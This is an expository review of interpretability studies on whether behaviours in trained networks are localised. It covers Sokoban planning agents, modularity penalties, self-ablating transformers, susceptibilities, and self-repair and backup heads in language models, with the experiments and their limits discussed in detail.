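In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays the game well. The version that later researchers studied has three 32-channel convolutional layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before every move. It learns only from reward and has no explicit model of the game, yet it solves more levels when given extra time before its first move.

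Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network forms a plan. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe received only the 32 channel values at one position in one layer, and its possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

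These probes did far better than similar ones given only the game board. Adding the neighbouring positions to a probe's input hardly improved it, so the network stores its plan for a square at the matching position in its own grid. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved during those steps, as expected if the network were refining a plan.

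A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. To make the network represent answer $k$ at a position $(x,y)$, they added the probe's direction for that answer, $w_k$, to the activity there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The experiment used levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Each edit added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size.

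| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, results varied widely between the five sets of random directions. In the third layer, the average and spread imply that at least one random set succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Apparently, a large enough disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it, whatever the disturbance represents. The clearest evidence is therefore for the box's route in the third layer, where random directions almost never worked.

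### Path channels and the loss of memory

Probes combine all 32 channels, so they don't show whether a few channels hold the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of another trained DRC network and found that many could be interpreted directly. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

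Of the 96 channels, 59 were classified as path channels. Twenty of these represent box movements in one direction, ten represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight select the next action, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero at each step, then let the network recalculate the channel from the current observation and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the current board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

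| Channels without memory | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels. Erasing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the memory of the 37 others. The path channels are therefore necessary for much of the agent's success, which the probe experiments could not show.

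The ablation measures how much the agent depends on a channel's memory, not on the channel as a whole. The clearest example is the four channels that pass the next action to the output layer. Editing them could change the agent's action 99.7 per cent of the time, so they almost completely control its moves. But they are among the 37 channels whose memory mattered little, because the network recomputes the next action at each step. Fixing them at a constant value would presumably severely impair the agent.

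Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the path channels to change the agent's next move. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe trained to read box movements. Editing the agent channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe trained to read the agent's own movements. The researchers suggest that probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the agent's actions. The agent channels scored low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

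### How the network builds and drops a plan

The network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Connections between channels extend these paths by copying activity from one square to the next in the appropriate direction. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and weaken it, so that another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these negative values positive, the adjoining part of the plan stopped weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9 per cent for those that hold short-term plans.

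Channels for different directions also suppress one another, so that only one route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. Removing the connections showed how the network chooses between plans without destroying part of the plan, as removing either channel would have done.

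Training rewards the agent for taking the shortest route, and it usually does, but no channel seems to record a route's length. The agent favours shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner during planning. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly completed plans, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route. When each plan had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. An experimenter who ablated channels to locate this preference might find nothing, because the preference comes from the order in which the network completes its plans.

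### Spread over squares, confined to channels

Suppose a network has only one channel for each direction, and the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice. The "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and the "right" channel at the next two. Ablating the "down" channel removes every downward push on the board, including these two. Ablating every channel at one square of the route removes only the push at that square. Whether the plan is localised therefore depends on the choice of components, since it is confined to two channels but spread over four squares.

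The real network has several channels for most directions, partly for speed. Each convolution can move information by only one square, so channels in successive layers let a plan grow several squares in a single step. Other channels store plans for different times. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first. These channels resemble one another, but not all of them are interchangeable.

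Identifiable channels can be numerous. The 59 path channels make up 61 per cent of the total, and if they all contributed equally and the others contributed nothing, the localisation index $L$ would be only 0.08. $L$ could be much higher for a single direction. Six channels are specific to pushing boxes down, and if they contributed equally to that behaviour and no others contributed, $L$ would be 0.40. The eleven cheese channels would give 0.29 on the same assumption. An experimenter could test the claim about directions by erasing the memory of the "down" channels and counting mistakes in downward and sideways pushes separately, then doing the same with the "right" channels. This would test for double dissociation, which the overall solve rate can't do.

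Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels, with similar connections between the channels, in four more networks of the same design, so the channels are not an accident of one training run. The ablation results, however, come from the main network. The architecture is probably part of the reason the channels recur. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can use one channel for "push right" across the whole board, whereas a fully connected network would have to learn the rule separately for each square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without this recurrent design, but Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

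## How training changes the degree of localisation

The Sokoban and Heist agents both learned from reward, but only the Heist agent reused its channels across targets, so reward alone doesn't determine how localised a behaviour becomes. Other training choices, such as the settings Bloom tuned, may matter too. To find out, researchers have to vary the training and compare the resulting networks.

### A penalty on long connections

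In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) added a penalty to PPO that encourages a policy network to split into separate parts. They used three small Minigrid tasks. In one, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys. The other two are versions of Dynamic Obstacles, the task Bloom used, one on a flat 4-by-4 grid and one on a three-dimensional grid.

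The policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their inputs were the positions of objects relative to the agent, with a separate number for each axis, and each action was a step along one axis. This made the task easy to divide by axis. Bloom's agent saw a grid of squares and had to turn before it could change direction, so its actions didn't divide by axis.

To define the penalty, Soligo and colleagues assigned every neuron a position on a flat sheet. Each layer is a row one unit wide, and the rows are one unit apart. A connection with weight $w_{ij}$ between neurons at a distance $d_{ij}$ then adds to the training loss:

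$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\big((d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

The sum covers all the connections, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty on a weight of 1 is about eight times as large for the longest possible connection as for one that runs straight to the next row. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is also smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones of the same total size. Ignoring distance, the penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2, whereas an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty would be the same for both.

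During training, the program also moved the most strongly connected neurons to whichever positions in their rows reduced the penalty most. Moving a neuron along with its connections doesn't change what the network computes, but it lowers the penalty for keeping useful connections. Near the end, the program deleted the weakest weights and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

As $\lambda$ increased, the networks separated into one part for each axis. In the obstacle tasks, the parts eventually became fully independent. For example, the horizontal position of the goal affected only the left and right actions. In the key task, the two parts continued to use the input that identifies the correct key, because they both needed it. In Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, the same training produced only one part. The penalty therefore exposes a division that the task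 allows rather than imposing one on every network.

Soligo and colleagues adapted the penalty from work by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), who had used it on regression and classification, so it can also divide networks trained without rewards into modules. The penalty also reduced return, which had fallen by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent in the key task by the time modules appeared.

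### Finding the modules and disabling them

Soligo and colleagues identified the modules automatically, in three steps:

1. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, groups neurons that have stronger connections to one another than random wiring would produce. It leaves out the inputs at first, then adds each one to the group it connects to most strongly.
2. The same algorithm groups the neurons again, this time by how closely their activity rises and falls together over 10,000 episodes.
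3. The program merges neighbouring groups from the first step for as long as this raises the score $M$.

$$M = \text{isolation} + \text{correlation alignment}$$

Isolation is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside the module, averaged over modules. Correlation alignment measures how well the grouping by weights matches the grouping by activity. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. Over ten training runs on each task, average isolation rose from 0.78 at the weakest penalty reported to 0.95 at the strongest, and alignment rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The method chooses groups that score well on both measures, so the rise with $\lambda$ is more informative than the scores themselves.

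To check what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues set every parameter in a module to −50 and ran 10,000 episodes. The table shows the results for two networks trained on the key task.

| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\lambda = 0.12$) | none | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| | up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| | left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
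| Weak ($\lambda = 0.02$) | none | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| | up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| | left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

The strongly penalised network showed a double dissociation in how often the agent made each kind of move. The weakly penalised network performed the task better but was less cleanly divided.

However, the replacement value makes the result look stronger than it is. Each module runs from the inputs to the actions it controls, so the intervention also changes the connections into those actions. Large negative values there could suppress the actions no matter where in the network the decision was made. Mean ablation would leave the actions available and remove only the information used to choose between them. Soligo and colleagues call their characterisation preliminary and suggest that future work modify activations instead of parameters.

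They also report that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks didn't increase the proportion of actions that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. But the damaged agents took far more actions per episode. In the three-dimensional network, the published frequencies imply that an average episode lasted 2.6 steps with the network intact and about 25 with the forward/backward module disabled. Failures per action fell from 8.9 to 2.4 per cent, but failures per episode rose from 23 to 60 per cent. Some of the extra failures were unavoidable, since an agent that can't move along one axis often can't reach the goal. Testing the agent only in episodes where the goal lies along the remaining axes would show whether its other decisions were still sound.

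Networks of the same design trained without the penalty had modules that were much less isolated, and only about 3 per cent of their weights were close to zero. The penalised networks needed 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters by the time modules appeared. Soligo and colleagues report no interventions on the unpenalised networks, so it isn't known whether ordinary PPO training had also mixed the functions. A densely wired network can still have specialised parts, as the clusters of neurons in the addition network showed.

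Separate wiring can also develop without a penalty. *Towards Understanding the Link Between Modularity and Performance in Neural Networks* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm on three control tasks. In all three, the modularity of the best networks rose over the generations, although selection rewarded only performance. In two tasks, modularity kept rising after performance had levelled off. However, modularity here describes the wiring, so a well-separated part may still contribute to several behaviours.

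### Training a network with parts missing

Evidence from language models shows more directly that a constraint during training can concentrate a function. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) built ablation into the training of a small transformer that learned to write children's stories. Extra weights, called gates, score the attention units and neurons for each input, and all but the $k$ highest-scoring units are set to zero.

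The model computes its output twice, with and without these ablations, and training reduces the sum of the two losses, so the model has to predict well even with most of its units missing. After training, the experimenters discard the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer. Dropout, a common training method, disables units at random, which encourages redundancy because any unit might be missing. Self-ablation encourages specialisation instead, because the model learns which units to keep for each input.

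Ferrao and colleagues then looked for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. An automatic search removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a fixed threshold. The ordinary model's circuit had 79 connections. The circuits in the eight self-ablating models had between 30 and 70, and two of them had 30. The self-ablating models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 13 to 22 per cent higher than the ordinary model's.

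A model that performs the task less confidently can also yield a smaller circuit, because removing a connection then changes the output less and fewer connections exceed the threshold. The number of connections didn't fall steadily as $k$ became smaller. But other measurements support greater specialisation. In the model Ferrao and colleagues examined most closely, neurons in the later layers responded to fewer kinds of word.

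The self-ablating models had smaller circuits without being sparser overall, as the average size of their weights was 41 to 73 per cent higher. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, obtained separate modules by removing most of the weights, so training can evidently concentrate a function in more than one way.

### Two controllers and two hands

Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control*, studied a case where the architecture already divides the network. Their simulated robot follows a moving target with its right hand while its left hand stays still against a push. Two recurrent networks, each with 64 units, control the arms. Both receive all the sensory information and exchange signals, but fixed multipliers of 80 to 20 give each network a stronger connection to the opposite arm. Training reduced errors in hand position directly,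 without reward.

Li and colleagues varied two aspects of the training. Either each controller learned from its own objective (tracking for the left controller, holding for the right) or both learned from the combined objective. The hands either kept the same jobs throughout or swapped them in half the trials. They trained each combination with five random seeds under 64 settings of motor noise, energy cost and communication delay.

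The specialisation score is based on whether each unit's activity responded more to the speed of the moving target or to the force of the push. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the controllers have the expected preferences. Separate objectives with fixed jobs gave the highest score, 0.081, compared with 0.029 for a shared objective with fixed jobs. Separate objectives were not enough by themselves, because they produced almost no specialisation of the expected kind when the hands exchanged jobs.

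Li and colleagues also ablated one controller at a time by multiplying its outputs by 0, 0.95, 0.975 or 0.99. Multiplying either controller's outputs by 0 ruined performance on both tasks, so both controllers were necessary, but this does not show whether there was any division of labour between them. A reduction of 5 per cent was more informative, as the next table shows.

| Training | Controller weakened by 5% | Change in tracking success (points) | Change in holding success (points) |
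|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objectives, fixed jobs | left | −19.9 | −7.4 |
| | right | −10.8 | −19.9 |
| Shared objective, fixed jobs | left | −6.1 | −0.1 |
| | right | −0.5 | −5.6 |
| Shared objective, exchanged jobs | left | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| | right | −0.7 | −9.1 |

Weakening the left controller mainly impaired tracking and weakening the right mainly impaired holding, whether or not the controllers had separate objectives. The impairments were more selective in the networks with a shared objective, even though their specialisation scores, which are based on activity, were less than half those of the networks with separate objectives.

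The fixed connections make the left controller drive mainly the right hand, which did the tracking in these tests. Weakening the left controller would therefore impair tracking even if both controllers had learned exactly the same functions, so Li and colleagues don't treat the size of the damage as an independent measure of specialisation.

Swapping the hands' jobs and repeating the ablation could distinguish between the two explanations. If the left controller specialises in tracking, weakening it should still impair tracking when the left hand does it. If the controller just drives the right hand, weakening it should instead impair holding, which the right hand would now be doing. The networks trained with a shared objective and exchanged jobs would suit this test, because they succeeded about 40 per cent of the time in either arrangement.

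### Susceptibilities

An ablation at the end of training shows the network at only one point. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's internal organisation throughout training by slightly changing its weights instead of removing components.

Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. The mouse's convolutional network learned by REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. The researchers divided the network into six components: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer.

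A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if one starting position became slightly more common in training. If $\Lambda$ is the original distribution of starting positions, the perturbed one is $(1-h)\Lambda + h\delta_s$, where $h$ is small and $\delta_s$ means always starting from position $s$ (which specifies where both the mouse and the cheese are). No retraining is needed to estimate the response. Instead, the experimenters take small random steps around the trained weights, favouring weights that perform well, and collect a sample of nearby networks. The susceptibility of component $C$ to position $s$ is then

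$$\chi_C(s) = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; G_s(w) - G(w)\big]$$

Here $G(w)$ is the regret, the gap between the best possible average return and the return of a network with weights $w$. $G_s(w)$ is the regret when every episode starts from $s$, and $\phi_C(w)$ is the extra regret caused by changes to component $C$ alone. A positive value means that more episodes starting from $s$ would increase the component's effective complexity. Effective complexity is high when few small changes to the weights leave the regret low.

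Susceptibilities avoid the crude replacement values used in ablation, but they describe only the neighbourhood of the trained weights, so they don't show whether the agent could perform the task without a given component. The table shows how the susceptibilities changed as the mouse learned.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | moves up or left at random, ignoring what it sees | starts where up and left can lead to the cheese stand out |
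| Phase 2 | goes to the top-left corner, collecting cheese on the way if possible | same starts stand out, mainly in convolutional blocks |
| Phase 3, beginning | goes directly to the cheese from anywhere | two clusters, one for starts that phase 2 already handled |
| Phase 3, end | the same | clusters merge and their spread shrinks about sevenfold |

The last two rows are the most useful, because the mouse behaves almost identically in both. At the start of phase 3, the network apparently handled the old and new cases differently, even though it chose good moves in all of them. A separate measure of complexity also fell throughout the phase. Ablating the same agent at two points in this phase might therefore show different degrees of localisation with no visible change in behaviour.

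The difference found in phase 1 could arise without the latent understanding of the grid's geometry that Elliott and colleagues infer from it. From most other starting positions, moving only up and left never reaches the cheese, so the return is already zero and small changes to the weights can hardly affect it.

### How Elliott and colleagues checked the results

One test removed a few starting positions from training. In phase 1, the mouse did better from these positions than from similar ones, where it rarely succeeded. The cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse was along the adjoining wall. Removing these positions reduced the share of agents that reached phase 3 from 91 to 67 per cent, while removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner left it at 89 per cent. With about 100 agents in each group, this is good evidence that the top-left positions help the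 network learn the final policy.

A second test used mice trained with the cheese placed completely at random. This training favours no direction, but in 79 per cent of 101 training runs, one or two directions from the cheese to the mouse had distinctly lower susceptibilities. The directions varied between runs and depended mainly on the network's initial weights. Elliott and colleagues then tried to steer each mouse away from the cheese. They recorded the network's activity with the cheese moved to the opposite side of the mouse, and added a growing fraction of the difference between this activity and the original until the mouse no longer chose to approach the real cheese.

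Steering in the last fully connected layer took a larger change for the distinct directions in 76 per cent of the networks tested. In the first convolutional block, the difference was small and reversed. Regret measured separately for each direction also correlated with the susceptibilities, at 0.77 and 0.87 in two groups of agents early in phase 3. Steering is the more independent check because the regret measurement relies on the same kind of sampled networks as the susceptibilities.

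By the end of training, only 2 of 97 networks still had distinct directions according to their susceptibilities, but the directions that had been distinct earlier remained harder to steer away from. Networks can therefore still treat directions differently after the clusters merge. In another group of agents, those that had skipped phase 2 showed a greater difference in steering than those that had gone through it. This contradicts the simplest explanation, that the difference is left over from phase 2.

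### Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning

The four main studies each varied something in training, but none of them compared reward with imitation.

| Study | Trained from reward | Varied in training | Runs per condition | Evidence about function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | yes | strength of the penalty | 10 | interventions on three penalised networks |
| Ferrao and colleagues | no | number of active units, type of gating | one result per setting | circuit size, neuron responses |
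| Li and colleagues | no | objectives, hands' jobs | 5 per setting | graded ablation |
| Elliott and colleagues | yes | starting positions | about 100 in the largest tests | susceptibilities, steering |

None of them varies weight decay either, although it is an obvious candidate given its role in the addition network and in Bloom's training. Soligo and colleagues come closest, since they trained networks with and without a different penalty on the weights. Intervening on their unpenalised networks too would complete that comparison.

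To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, an experimenter could train four groups of networks on one task, with the same architecture and the same coding of observations:

| | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from reward | PPO agent | PPO agent |
| Learns by imitation | copy of that agent | copy of that agent |

Ten runs in each group would require 40 small networks. Each copy would start from the same initial weights as its PPO agent and learn to reproduce the agent's action probabilities on the states the agent visits. The copy and the agent would then behave almost identically, so a difference in localisation could not come from a difference in behaviour. The experimenter would ablate the same kinds of component in every network, measure several behaviours separately, and include random sets of components for comparison.

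If PPO agents were consistently more localised than their copies, with and without weight decay, that would be evidence that learning from reward affects localisation. If both the agents and their copies were localised, but only with weight decay, then weight decay would be the better explanation. If all four groups were equally localised, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the task or the architecture.

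Testing Bloom's result would require a fifth group, made up of imitators that receive a reward-to-go and learn from failures as well as successes. Comparing them with the plain copies would show whether a head like Head 0 develops only under that kind of training.

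## Whether localisation carries over to larger models

Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the clean division of labour in his first network to reappear in larger ones. A study from May 2026 comes closer to testing this than most, because it ablates single attention heads in a large language model inside an agent that controls a robot. Most of the other evidence comes from language models that answer questions and complete sentences.

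### One head in a robot agent

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) trained an agent to manipulate cubes in a simulation. The agent contained one of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model pretrained on text. That layer has 32 heads and 488 million parameters. Bektursun kept its weights fixed and trained only the parts around it, using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded episodes and their rewards.

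The ablation focused on head 28, which Bektursun had selected using English text. In 95 sentences, this head attended to matching words 3.7 times as strongly as the average head in six neighbouring layers. The control was head 5, a head in the same layer with a low score. Over 30 episodes, the intact agent succeeded 19 times. It succeeded 3 times with head 28 zeroed and 14 times with head 5 zeroed. Zeroing head 28 therefore reduced successes by 16, which is 3.2 times the reduction of 5 from zeroing head 5.

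Bektursun also removed each of the layer's other heads in turn.

| Head removed | Fall in success rate (points) | Rank among 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 18 | 60.0 | 1 |
| Heads 0 and 25 | 56.7 each | 2–3 |
| Head 28 (named) | 53.3 | 4 |
| Average head | 25.9 | – |
| Head 5 (control) | 16.7 | 23 |

The ranking supports the claim that head 28 is important but undermines any claim that the behaviour is located there. Three other heads did at least as much damage, and a head chosen at random would have had a 1 in 8 chance of ranking in the top four. The control was also unusually harmless. Compared with the average head, the named head cost only 2.1 times as much. (The top four are separated by just two episodes, so their exact order is uncertain.)

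In the table, removing a single head lowers the agent's success rate by an average of 26 points, out of 63. Across all 32 heads, these losses add up to about 13 times the agent's success rate, so many heads must be necessary at once. Zero ablation may exaggerate this, as may using a success rate that is sensitive to every small error, but the result looks very different from Bloom's.

The ratio of 3.2 was also the highest from five training runs, where the lowest was 1.17 and the average was 1.82. It fell to 1.2 when Bektursun used a control head with similarly large output weights. Within the layer, removing heads with higher word-matching scores tended to do less damage, so the score was a poor guide to which heads the robot needed.

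Bektursun's main claim is weaker and concerns all 192 heads in the six layers. Four heads were both especially important for simple tasks on strings of bits and high-scoring on word matching, a larger overlap than chance would explain. But when Bektursun kept only those four heads and zeroed the other 188, performance on all four tasks fell to about chance. Removing only those four heads greatly reduced performance on three of the tasks but barely affected the fourth, associative recall, where the error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.07, so other heads could evidently perform that task without them.

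### How self-repair hides a component

In a deep network, a later component can change its output when an earlier one is missing. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass and can affect the result of an ablation.

Head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct action. Head B, in a later layer, normally adds 0.2 but adds 1.7 if A's output is missing from the residual stream. The rest of the network adds 1.0.

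| Removed | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | – |
| A, with B held fixed | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Removing A takes away 2.0, but B puts back 1.5, so the experimenter sees a fall of only 0.5. Removing B alone costs 0.2, because A is still doing the work. Both heads look unimportant, yet removing them together costs 2.2, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

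$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

which here is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model with 7 billion parameters can compensate for an ablated layer. While the model completed factual sentences, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt. In the examples they describe, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted word. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower that word's logit, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, so a network can learn to compensate for missing parts even if none were missing in training.

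Rushing and Nanda found the same repair after removing single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30 per cent of the effect to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2 per cent, a logit of 15 for the correct word rises by about 0.3, even if no other component changes its output.

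Bloom's first network had little capacity for self-repair, because its two heads shared a layer, it had no normalisation steps and its MLP amplified the heads' effects. In a deeper model, later layers may compensate for the removal of a head that contributes as much as Bloom's did, so a small effect from ablating one head is poor evidence that the behaviour is spread out.

### Measuring the backups

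The best-documented case is the task in which GPT-2 small ends a sentence with the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally supply the name. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Because of this masking, the most cited of the three main heads ranks only 138th of the model's 144 heads in *MechRL*, which ranks them by how much removing each one harms this task beyond general damage.

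Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each remaining head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once without them:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect when the main heads are missing} - \text{effect in the intact model}$$

In the invented example, removing B causes a drop of 0.2 when A is present and 1.7 when A is missing, so B's growth is the difference, 1.5. In GPT-2 small, a documented backup head had higher growth than another head 94 per cent of the time. The best score calculated from the intact model alone ranked the backup higher 67 per cent of the time. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the method detects a response to the loss of particular heads. After the main heads were removed, holding the heads selected by the method at their normal outputs sharply reduced the correct name's lead, which confirms that the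 selected heads were compensating for the loss.

The method needs only two ablations per candidate head, but the experimenter must already know the main set. Gong and colleagues also used it to complete circuits in eight other models, where it worked better than adding the same number of random heads.

### Counterweights and a concentrated verdict

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the word "repair" is misleading. On their account, many compensating components are counterweights that always oppose an earlier component, so removing that component leaves them with less to oppose.

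They tested this by giving four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge true or false. Instead of just removing a neuron's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later component $r$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

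Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. The component contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the signal is removed and +4 when it is reversed. An experimenter who tested only the first two settings might think a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two intermediate ones fairly well, which is good evidence of a graded response within that range. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the results don't show how much of all self-repair works this way. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

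The same experiments provide the strongest evidence here that a narrow decision can depend heavily on one or two neurons even in a model with billions of parameters. In Llama 3 8B, setting one neuron to the value it takes for the opposite verdict cut the model's preference for the correct answers by 53 per cent. In the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54 to 57 per cent.

But the intervention made those neurons favour the wrong answer, which should do more damage than removing their signal, and the models still preferred the correct answer on average. Much of the models' confidence depended on those neurons, although the rest of the network could still produce the correct answer.

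### Removing heads to improve performance

If some components oppose others, removing the right ones might improve performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal has this effect in three language models of about 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3. Each model has between 576 and 672 heads. The tasks were arithmetic, writing code, choosing the most likely continuation of a text and answering yes/no questions.

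For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of those ten (175 sets) and tested the best one on new examples.

Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3's accuracy in arithmetic rose the most, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Nine of the 12 gains were below 3 points, and some of these came from few examples. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain in coding, for instance, was 8 more problems solved out of 500.

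Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy only on the task for which they chose the heads, so their experiments don't show how often such a deletion harms another capability. A deletion that improves arithmetic might harm coding, improve it or have no effect on it. They cite Bair and colleagues, who found small sets of heads whose removal severely impaired one task but had little effect on unrelated ones.

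The evidence that one deletion can help one task and harm another comes from a theorem about a much smaller model, with one attention layer, three heads and three input features. Two tasks share the first feature, $U$. The model should ignore $U$ in task A and multiply it by $a$ in task B. Because the model cannot distinguish the tasks, joint training leads it to multiply $U$ by $a/2$ in both, as a compromise. Each of the other two features is useful to only one task.

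Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent puts almost all of each feature's weight into a single head, provided that the initial weights are small and random and the training steps are small enough. Each head is equally likely to win each feature. Removing the head that carries $U$ then helps task A without losing anything useful, as long as that head carries neither of the other features. Each of them has a 2/3 chance of ending up elsewhere, so the probability is

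$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$$

With $a = 2$, both tasks start with an average squared error of about 1. Removing the head reduces task A's error to about 0 and raises task B's to about 4. Task A improves because the deletion removes a compromise that was best for the two tasks together.

The figure of 4/9 is a probability over random starting weights in this small model, so it is not an estimate for language models. The theorem also assumes noiseless data, features that are separate from the start and heads that can't mix them. A real language model can usually distinguish arithmetic from coding and doesn't have to use one compromise for both. Nguyen and colleagues present the theorem as one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains their gains.

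The proof shows that ordinary gradient descent can localise features without a reward or a penalty on the weights. In this model, the total weight on each feature determines performance, and training could have divided that total among the heads in any proportion. It concentrated each feature because of how training started.

### Few changed weights, many affected components

Reinforcement learning might also seem to localise behaviour in large models because it changes only a minority of their weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after this kind of training and found that about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed 85 to 94 per cent. In two cases, they repeated the reinforcement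 learning while updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same model.

However, changing a small share of the weights can still affect most of a network's components. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. If 5 per cent of the weights change and the changes are spread evenly, a neuron with 4,000 input weights has about 200 changed ones, and practically every neuron in the network is affected.

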